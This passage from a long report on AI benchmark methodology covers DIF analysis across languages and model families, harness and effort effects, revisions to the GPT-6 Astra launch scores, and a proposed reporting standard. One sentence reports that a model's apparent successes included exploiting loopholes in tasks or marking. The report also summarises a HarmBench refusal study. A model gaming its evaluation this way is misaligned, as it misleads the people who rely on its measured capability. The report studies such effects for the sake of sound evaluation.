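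A separate part of the study, covering 1,348 models on the reasoning tasks in BIG-Bench Hard, shows how badly this kind of effect can distort a score. In one task, Web of Lies, the model has to work out whether someone is telling the truth. BgGPT got all 122 questions with the answer "Yes" right and all 128 with the answer "No" wrong, while Hebrew-Gemma did the opposite. They scored 48.8% and 51.2%, and the 2.4-point gap reflects only how many questions of each type the task contains. Each model presumably gave the same answer every time, but the records show only which answers were marked correct.

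Statistically removing such habits from the scores in one setting is a poor substitute for running the other setting. Luo and colleagues estimated how much each model's score depended on which answers were correct, then recalculated the ranking without that part. Two models that had differed by 14 right answers out of 5,761 ended up 717 places apart. When the researchers made a similar adjustment to the label scores of 17 models, the correlation with the ranking from unlabelled text scoring fell from 0.98 to 0.88.

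Personality tests provide the clearest failures of invariance, though they provide little evidence about capability. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (Sühr, Samadi and colleagues, 2023) compared GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 with about a million people. The models tended to agree with both a statement and its opposite, such as being introverted and being extraverted. This tendency was clearly abnormal in GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. In GPT-4 it was stronger than in 89% of people, which is unusual but not statistically significant. On another questionnaire, people's answers fall into five separate traits, but none of the models reproduced those traits under any of three prompt setups, so the test fails at the configural level of the factor model.

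These models are old, but question format remains a problem. Contreras tested newer models for the same tendencies using direct statements and short scenarios. The 25 models' rankings in the two formats were unrelated (average correlation −0.07), even though answers to the direct statements were highly consistent over repeated runs. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (Jung, Lutz and colleagues, 2025) found that 17 models answered tests of sexism, racism and morality much less consistently when the answer options were in reverse order. A benchmark can therefore give very repeatable scores in one format and measure something else in another.

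### Tests across languages, model families and harnesses

Translation changes the wording of every question. Dhar and colleagues tested about 100 models on school maths problems in 11 languages and on a version of MMLU in seven. Their anchors were the questions whose difficulty ranking varied least between languages, and they tested the others for DIF relative to English. On average, 48.3% of the maths questions and 31.8% of the MMLU questions were significantly harder or easier than in English, even after allowing for differences in overall difficulty between languages. Swahili had the highest rate on MMLU, at 69%.

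Discrimination varied across languages even more than difficulty. The languages' rankings of the maths questions agreed at 0.54 for difficulty and only 0.19 for discrimination, on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1. The factor model's loadings may therefore also differ across languages, so even the gaps between models may not be comparable. All the models had fewer than 20 billion parameters, and translation may affect larger models less.

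DIF between model families can affect a comparison even when every model runs under the same setting. Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, looked for it among Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Phi models. They ranked the models again on the half of each benchmark with the least DIF, keeping the mix of topics and difficulty the same. To avoid circularity, they chose the questions using some developers' models and ranked the other developers' models. Overall, the rankings hardly changed. The table shows how often two models from different families swapped places when they had been within 1 point of each other.

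| Benchmark | Reversed on low-DIF questions | Reversed on a random half | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 47.1% | 18.5% | 28.6 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 42.1% | 25.2% | 16.9 |
| MMLU | 40.7% | 16.3% | 24.4 |
| HellaSwag | 30.9% | 11.4% | 19.5 |
| WinoGrande | 33.8% | 34.7% | −0.9 |

On four of the five benchmarks, a lead of less than 1 point often depends on which questions are included. Differences between model families are only part of the reason, because near-ties within a family also reversed about 10 points more often than on random halves. No family gained consistently across benchmarks, so the results don't justify adding or subtracting points for a particular family.

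DIF can also indicate that a benchmark measures several things at once. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models on HarmBench, which tests whether models refuse harmful requests. When they matched the models on overall score, 13 of 398 questions showed DIF. When they instead matched them on separate scores for direct requests, requests inside a longer scenario and requests for copyrighted text, only one question did. Most likely, the two companies' models have different strengths, which the overall score mixes together. But matching on narrow scores can also hide real differences between the companies' models, and the groups were small.

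For harnesses, researchers have mainly tried to separate ability into a model part and a harness part. *Agent psychometrics* (2026) did this with results from the benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.0. Its estimates of model ability correlated at 0.974 with estimates from a single shared harness, Terminus 2. This correlation is weaker evidence than it seems, because both sets of estimates used the Terminus 2 results and the average model had run in only about three harnesses. Adding the two parts also ignores any interaction between model and harness. *Model or Scaffold?* (2026) includes an interaction term, as Hardy and colleagues did in their reliability analysis.

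### Where the methods fit AI badly

AI benchmarks usually have many questions and few models to test, whereas human testing programmes have thousands of unrelated test-takers and often fewer than a hundred questions. *Model or Scaffold?* cites a warning that 30 test-takers are too few to estimate the properties of individual questions well. Adding more models helps less than it seems to, because many are variants of the same few. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* notes that a leaderboard with about 4,500 models has this problem, and that there is no agreed definition of a representative sample of models. Jung and colleagues left factor analysis out of their study for this reason.

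Repeated trials don't solve the problem. In the worked test, suppose each band has 20 models, and each model answers five times per condition, giving the same answer every time. The 100 trials then contain only 20 independent results, and the 95% interval for the odds ratio widens to 0.95–5.0, which includes 1, or no effect. Contreras avoided this error by giving all of a model's runs together the weight of one test-taker. Comparing each model with itself under the two conditions can recover some precision, but 20 models can't represent models in general.

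If an evaluator wants to know only how a setting affects models A and B, enough reruns of those two models will show each one's success rate on each question directly, so the evaluator doesn't need a sample of other models.

Matching models on ability also requires groups whose abilities overlap. Xiao and Cheng first tried to compare models released before a benchmark with models released after it. The older models were so much weaker that hardly any could be paired with an equally able newer model, and on GSM8K the estimated effect changed from positive to negative depending on how the researchers averaged the questions. Someone comparing a leading model with a very weak one would face the same difficulty.

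Finally, the anchors may themselves have DIF. *DIF Statistical Inference without Knowing Anchoring Items* (2021) warns that a few bad anchors can make the results misleading. A common remedy is purification, in which the researcher removes the anchors that show DIF, estimates ability again and repeats the test. Other methods choose the anchors automatically. *DIF Analysis with Unknown Groups and Anchor Items* (2023) assumes that only a few questions have DIF. This assumption is reasonable for a carefully edited exam but doubtful for a setting that may affect half the benchmark, as translation did for the maths problems.

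### A minimum test for two models

A test for two models can avoid most of these problems by working with changes in their success rates.

1. **Group the questions in advance.** Use features that the setting might affect, such as the amount of working needed, the answer format or the correct option.
2. **Run both models under both settings.** Use the same questions and repeat each run.
3. **Check the answers for faults.** Cut-off or unreadable answers can look like DIF. Fix the fault and rerun both models before going further.
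4. **Calculate the shift in the gap for each group.** This is A's change in score minus B's change.
5. **Compare the shifts with their standard errors.** Look at the total and at each group, because opposite shifts can cancel.

Here is an invented result for a benchmark with 100 questions in each group.

| Questions | A's change with brief answers | B's change with brief answers | Shift in the gap |
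|---|---|---|---|
| Little working | 0 | −5 | +5 |
| Much working | −10 | −5 | −5 |
| All | −5 | −5 | 0 |

Brevity helps A relative to B on short problems and hurts A relative to B on long ones. These effects cancel out, so the overall gap is the same under both settings. Someone who looked only at the totals would wrongly conclude that brevity affects both models equally. The overall score now reflects a different mix of strengths, and it would mislead a buyer whose work consists mostly of long problems.

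A single run would probably miss this. With the rerun variance assumed in the previous section, the shift in each group has a standard error of at least 6 points after one run per configuration and 1.9 points after ten. Testing individual questions takes far more runs. If both models get a question right about half the time, the standard error is still about 32 points after ten runs per configuration. Testing a few groups is usually better than searching for single bad questions, especially since 200 separate tests at the 5% level would flag about ten questions by chance.

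If the intervals for every group exclude any shift large enough to matter, the evaluator can treat the setting as affecting both models alike. Otherwise, the evaluator should publish the scores for each setting separately, with the results for each group of questions, rather than average them into one measure of ability.

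## Report the settings, and judge reports that leave them out

Separate scores for each setting help only if readers can tell which setting produced which score. Launch announcements often leave this out. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 is a good example because its scores changed after publication.

### The GPT-6 Astra launch table

*OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026, Fortune) reports that OpenAI changed several scores in the announcement after first publishing it. Forlini compared archived copies of the page and, according to TNW, found five altered metrics, including these three.

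| Score | First version | Later versions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, hallucination rate (lower is better) | 4.2% | 2%, then 4.2% again |
| Claude Fable 5.1, FrontierMath | 87.8% | 78%, then 83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ExploitBench | 5.5% | 11.5% |

OpenAI told Fortune that most results vary by a few points depending on the model version, harness and run. It also said it had corrected the numbers to give its best estimate of the performance available to users, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI多次修改GPT-6 Astra基准测试数据，部分成绩一度大幅变化* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Fortune article.

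Some of the changes worked against Astra. Two Anthropic scores on a medical benchmark went up, and doubling Sol's ExploitBench score made Astra's improvement over Sol look smaller. But Sol's new score came from a reasoning level that OpenAI doesn't sell, so no customer could reproduce it. OpenAI said it was looking into restoring the old score.

The drop in the hallucination rate from 4.2% to 2% could be due to chance, depending on the number of questions. If the two figures came from separate runs of 100 questions, the standard error of the difference would be about 2.4 points, so the drop could easily be due to chance. With 5,000 questions per run, the standard error would be about 0.35 points, and the drop would almost certainly not be due to chance. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, two Stanford researchers whom TNW quotes, found that the document accompanying the model didn't give the number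 of questions.

Fable 5.1's score moved by almost 10 points, which is more than "a few". OpenAI reported 98% for Astra on the hardest tier of FrontierMath. If Fable's figures are for the same tier, Astra's lead went from 10 points to 20 and then to 15. Astra was ahead in every version, but the size of its lead was unclear.

The draft that OpenAI sent to journalists gave Astra 98.6% on ARC-AGI-3, while the published announcement gave 99.9%. The first matches Astra's Provider Adapter score at max effort and the second its score at high effort, so OpenAI probably replaced the score from the highest effort level with the best score from any level. The difference here is only 1.3 points, but on a benchmark where scores are further from 100%, choosing the best of six effort levels could add several points.

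Vincent Sunn Chen of the data company Snorkel AI partly defended the revisions. He told Fortune that scores often shift in the last hours before a launch because the model version, harness and marking are all still changing. He suggested that companies say what changed whenever they revise a published figure. A dated note with the old score, the new score and the reason would be enough.

### What existing proposals require

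Several groups have proposed lists of what a report should contain. Three appeared earlier in this report: the list in OpenAI's playbook, ARC Prize's testing policy, and the GRID card, a disclosure form that Li and colleagues propose in *SafetyRepro*. Zhang and colleagues propose a Harness Card alongside their study of coding agents. *A Reporting Checklist for Large Language Models in Behavioural Science* (Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues, July 2026) presents *GUIDE-LLM*, a checklist with 14 core items and several optional ones.

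The table shows which settings each of them names explicitly.

| Setting | OpenAI's playbook | GRID card | Harness Card | ARC Prize | GUIDE-LLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact model version | Partly | Yes | No | Partly | Yes |
| Access route | No | No | No | Partly | Yes |
| System prompt | Partly | No | No | No | Yes |
| Reasoning effort | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Token limits | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | Yes |
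| Sampling settings | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Harness and tools | Yes | No | Yes, in detail | Yes | Partly |
| Memory limit of the container | No | No | No | No | No |
| Number of runs | Partly | Partly | No | Yes | Yes |
| Whether the ranking holds under other settings | No | Yes | No | Partly | No |

None of the five covers everything, and none requires reporting the memory limit, although changing it moved one Claude model's score by 6 points in Anthropic's tests. ARC Prize also publishes its harness code, so readers can look up some settings that its policy doesn't mention.

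OpenAI's list is the only one that starts with the claim the test is meant to support. It also includes checks for false successes, refusals, leaked answers and broken tasks, which can matter as much as any setting. When METR tested GPT-5.4, the raw results implied that the model could complete tasks that take people about 13 hours. The estimate fell to about 6 hours after reviewers removed the successes in which the model had exploited a loophole in the task or the marking.

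The Harness Card has seven groups of fields, covering how the harness runs commands, describes tools, manages the history, retries, keeps records, checks answers and grants permissions. It has no field for reasoning effort or sampling, and Zhang and colleagues' own experiment shows why it needs them. They report a limit of 4,096 output tokens and a timeout of 180 seconds, and say that all other model settings were at their defaults. To find out each model's reasoning effort, a reader would have to look up three companies' default levels at the time of the experiment.

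The GRID card records the score under one configuration, the range of scores under a named set of others, and how often the ranking changed. It ends with a list of what the evaluator did not vary. But Li and colleagues admit that a company could choose configurations that make its model look good and then fill in the card truthfully. They think someone other than the company making the claim should be in charge of the card.

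*GUIDE-LLM* covers the model's own settings best. Item B.2 covers the access route, including whether the questions were separate or part of one conversation. Item B.3 covers the configuration, from temperature and repetition penalties to compression and reasoning effort. However, the checklist is meant for behavioural and social science, where most studies use a model as a tool. Reporting how the researchers compared models and how much computing they used is optional, but it should be mandatory for anyone who publishes a comparison.

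*Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) is stricter and requires researchers who benchmark models to report the configuration of every model, not just the one they are promoting.

Official requirements are less specific about settings. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to document their evaluation methods, criteria and results, but they give this documentation to regulators on request and don't have to publish it. NIST, the American standards institute, released voluntary draft guidance on automated benchmarks in January 2026. STREAM, a voluntary standard from 2025, covers how developers report tests of chemical and biological risks.

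### Two precedents from computer benchmarking

Computer makers had a similar dispute about tuning long before AI companies did. SPEC, a consortium, publishes tests that measure how fast a computer runs a set of programs. A compiler first translates each program into machine instructions, and a manufacturer can get better results by tuning the compiler separately for every program, which most customers would never do.

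SPEC's CPU 2017 benchmark has two kinds of result. For the required *base* result, the tester must use the same compiler options for all programs in the same language. For the optional *peak* result, the tester may choose different options for each program. The report must list the hardware, software and compiler options. Readers can compare different computers' base results, and the difference between one computer's base and peak results shows how much the extra tuning added.

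ARC Prize's Standard and Provider Adapter scores work similarly. SPEC's rule goes further because it stops a manufacturer from publishing only the more flattering number. An equivalent rule for AI would let a company publish a score from its own harness only alongside one from a shared harness. The comparison isn't perfect because a harness can do part of the task for the model, whereas compiler options change how fast a program runs but not what it has to compute.

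MLPerf, a set of speed tests for AI hardware and software, has two divisions and lists their results separately. In the *closed* division, every entrant runs an equivalent version of the same AI model and has to reach the same accuracy, so that a faster result reflects a better machine. In the *open* division, entrants may use a different model. Entrants submit their code and a description of their system. Someone comparing AI models instead of machines needs to let the model vary and hold the harness and computing resources fixed.

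### A minimum standard

A score is reproducible if someone else could repeat the test and expect the same result, apart from chance. Two scores are comparable if no difference in settings could explain the gap between them, or if any such difference is part of what is being compared, as when a customer compares two finished products.

Scores can be reproducible without being comparable, and vice versa. Google described in detail how Gemini Ultra got its 90.0% on MMLU, but that score isn't comparable with GPT-4's 86.4%, which came from a different procedure. An evaluator who tests two chat apps side by side on the same afternoon can compare them as products, but nobody can repeat the test once the apps have changed.

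A minimum standard therefore needs separate requirements for the two.

| Field | To make one score reproducible, state | To make two scores comparable, ensure |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The exact version and the dates of the test | Both ran over the same period |
| Tasks and marking | The benchmark version, the number of tasks and the marking code | Both are the same |
| Instructions | The full text of the system prompt and task instructions | The task instructions are the same |
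| Effort and budget | The effort level, all limits, and the tokens and money used | The budgets match, or the report shows scores at several budgets |
| Sampling | The values, or that users can't change them | Both use one shared value or both use the developer's recommendation |
| Harness | The name, version, tools and step limit | Both use the same one, or the claim is about products |
| Computer | The memory, time limits and network access | Both have the same |
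| Access route | The app, API or host | Both use the same kind of route |
| Runs | The number of runs, the spread, and the failed or cut-off answers | The report gives the uncertainty of the gap |
| Choice of settings | How many configurations the evaluator tried, and how they chose this one | Each model had the same number of tries |

The last row matters because a complete list of settings doesn't reveal that it belongs to the best of ten attempts.

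Evaluators should write down the value of each setting, or "unknown" if they can't find it. They should never leave a field blank to mean "default", because defaults change. It also helps to publish one complete request to each model exactly as the software sent it, since this reveals settings that nobody thought to list.

This standard requires one good comparison, not a factorial design. If the two models' results are close, the evaluator should add a second configuration or limit the conclusion to the configuration tested.

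### An example report

Here is a complete report on an invented comparison of two models.

| Field | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Comparison in one shared harness at about equal cost | Same |
| Version | model-a-2026-10-12 | model-b-2026-09-30 |
| Dates | 9–13 November 2026, alternating between models | Same |
| Tasks | 400 software repairs, benchmark version 2.1 | Same |
| Marking | A repair counts if all the project's tests pass | Same |
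| Access route | Developer's own API | Developer's own API |
| System prompt | The harness's standard prompt, attached | Same |
| Reasoning effort | high | xhigh |
| Average cost per task | $1.10 | $1.05 |
| Token limits | 64,000 per response, 5 million per task | Same |
| Tasks stopped by a limit | 0.5% | 0.8% |
| Temperature and top-p | Users can't change them | Users can't change them |
| Harness | mini-SWE-agent, exact version attached, 300 steps | Same |
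| Container | 4 GB guaranteed, 12 GB hard limit, no internet | Same |
| Runs | 3 | 3 |
| Average score | 64.0% | 59.5% |

*Gap:* A leads by 4.5 points (95% interval 0.8 to 8.2).

The evaluator fixed all settings on 2 November. A trial on 30 other tasks showed that B at xhigh costs about as much as A at high. The evaluator tried no other configuration on the 400 tasks.

In a second harness, OpenCode, model A led by 2 points on a random sample of 100 tasks, with one run per model. A change in the gap of less than about 10 points could be due to chance.

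*Not varied:* Other effort levels, other prompts and other kinds of programming work.

*Interests:* Neither developer paid for the test or supplied free access.

The effort labels differ deliberately, because the comparison is at equal cost. The interval uses the same assumptions about noise as the earlier calculations for test designs. It excludes zero, so the report supports the conclusion that A solved more of these repairs than B in mini-SWE-agent at about a dollar per task. The report can't rule out that B would win in OpenCode, because 100 tasks are enough to detect only a large change.

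### Cost, secrecy and hidden settings

Publishing the settings in the table costs almost nothing, because the evaluator's software already contains nearly all of them. People who object to reporting standards most often say that they cost too much, but they are confusing recording settings with testing more of them.

Testing more configurations costs money, but sometimes very little. Zhang and colleagues recommend running at least two models in at least two harnesses. They report that running GPT-5.4 and GLM-5.1 in the minimal and full harnesses cost about $91 in total. A single run of Astra on ARC-AGI-3 cost over $17,000, so it is reasonable to publish results for fewer configurations there, provided the report doesn't claim that they hold in others.

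Companies may also want to protect trade secrets, and OpenAI makes its own list subject to security and confidentiality. Secrecy is sometimes justified, since publishing a private benchmark's questions would ruin it, and a company may not want competitors to copy its system prompt. But a company can withhold the text of a prompt and still say how long it is, whether it contains advice on the tasks and whether customers get the same one. It can also let an independent evaluator read it. If the company won't do this, it can publish the score as a result for its product, but it shouldn't present a lead over a competitor as a difference between the models.

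Some settings are hidden from the evaluator too, so the software engineering guidelines sensibly require researchers to report whatever part of the configuration they can see. For commercial tools, this always includes the configured model name, the version and the date.

The wording of a report also matters. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) includes a completed GUIDE-LLM form that lists the system prompt as "No researcher-specified system message". This is more accurate than "no system prompt", because the researchers can't know whether the company providing the model added one. The form also includes a warning that the model names it lists could point to different versions later.

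A fixed standard will also go out of date. The GRID card has fields for temperature and worked examples but none for reasoning effort, which probably matters more for today's leading models. If the standard had a version number, as *GUIDE-LLM* does (the current checklist is version 1.1), readers would know which fields existed when someone filled it in. If it required the complete request as well as the named fields, future readers could look up a setting that nobody considered important at the time.

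### How to judge a published gap

Most readers have to judge comparisons that don't meet any of these standards. The following steps work for a launch announcement, a leaderboard or a research paper.

1. Write down the exact claim. "Model A scored higher in its own product" needs much less evidence than "model A is more capable".
2. List the two configurations side by side, using the fields of the minimum standard. Look in the footnotes, the appendix and any public code, because the main table rarely has them.
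3. Mark each field as matched, different or unknown. If a report says "default", look up what the default was on the date of the test.
4. For each field that isn't matched, find out how far that setting has moved scores on the same benchmark or a similar one.
5. Work out how large a setting effect would erase the gap, and ask whether an effect of that size is plausible.
6. Reduce the claim to what the evidence still supports.

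For the fifth step, a rough rule is that the gap should exceed

2 × √(SE² + *s*₁² + *s*₂² + …)

where SE is the chance error of the gap and each *s* is the typical effect of one unmatched setting on the gap. Suppose model A leads by 5 points with a standard error of 2. The harnesses differ, which typically shifts the gap by 3 points, and the memory limits are unknown, which typically shifts it by 1. The threshold is 2 × √(4 + 9 + 1), or about 7.5 points, so the lead is too small to credit to the model. If both settings had matched, the threshold would have been 4 points and the lead would have passed.

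The rule assumes that the unmatched settings are equally likely to favour either model. If the report shows that one model had less thinking time, the error probably favours the other, and the reader should subtract a plausible estimate of that advantage before applying the rule. A company comparing its new model with a competitor's has more reason to look for good settings for its own, so an unknown setting in its comparison is more likely to favour the company's model.

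Anthropic advises doubting leads of under 3 points on agent benchmarks for a similar reason. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, moderate differences in computing resources moved scores by just under 2 points, and chance adds another 1 to 2.

A three-point lead is a sensible minimum for agent benchmarks, but a larger one may still not reflect a difference in capability. The threshold accounts only for moderate differences in resources, not for differences in harness or effort, which can have much larger effects. Small benchmarks also need a higher threshold because their scores have more chance error.

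### A worked example

Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) scores Claude Fable 5.1 at 70 and GPT-6 Astra at 67 on its index of coding agents. A reader might conclude that Fable 5.1 is the better model for programming.

| Field | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks and marking | Coding Agent Index | Coding Agent Index | Matched |
| Harness | Claude Code | Codex | Different |
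| Reasoning effort | Not given beside the score | Apparently max | Unknown |
| Score | 70 | 67 | Gap of 3 |

Artificial Analysis names the harness next to each score, so the most important difference is easy to find. If Claude Code raises Fable 5.1's score by 3 points more than Codex raises Astra's, compared with running both in one shared harness, the models are level.

An effect of that size is plausible. In Liu and Han's tests, most changes of harness moved a model's score by less than 5 points, but a few moved it by 8 or more. METR found no significant difference between these two products and its own harnesses, but it used older models and a different measure. Even with no chance error, a 3-point lead would count in favour of the model under the rough rule only if the typical harness effect were below 1.5 points. No study has shown that it is that small.

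The evidence therefore shows that Fable 5.1 in Claude Code scored slightly higher than Astra in Codex on this index in September 2026, but not which model is better at programming. A firm choosing between the two products should also look at the price. Artificial Analysis found that Astra cost less than half as much per task as Fable 5, an earlier Anthropic model that scored about the same. If Fable 5.1 costs about as much as Fable 5, many firms would accept Astra's score, which is 3 points lower, to save that much.

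Missing information matters less when the gap between scores is large. Astra beat GPT-5.6 Sol by 54.9 points on ARC-AGI-3 in the Standard harness, although ARC Prize didn't give the harness version and Sol may have had a smaller budget. At maximum effort, even switching to the Provider Adapter raised Astra's score by only 35.9 points. An unreported update to the Standard harness is very unlikely to add more than that, so Astra is almost certainly better than Sol at these games in that harness. The missing details make the size of the lead uncertain, so a careful reader would quote the 54.9 points with a caveat about the budget.
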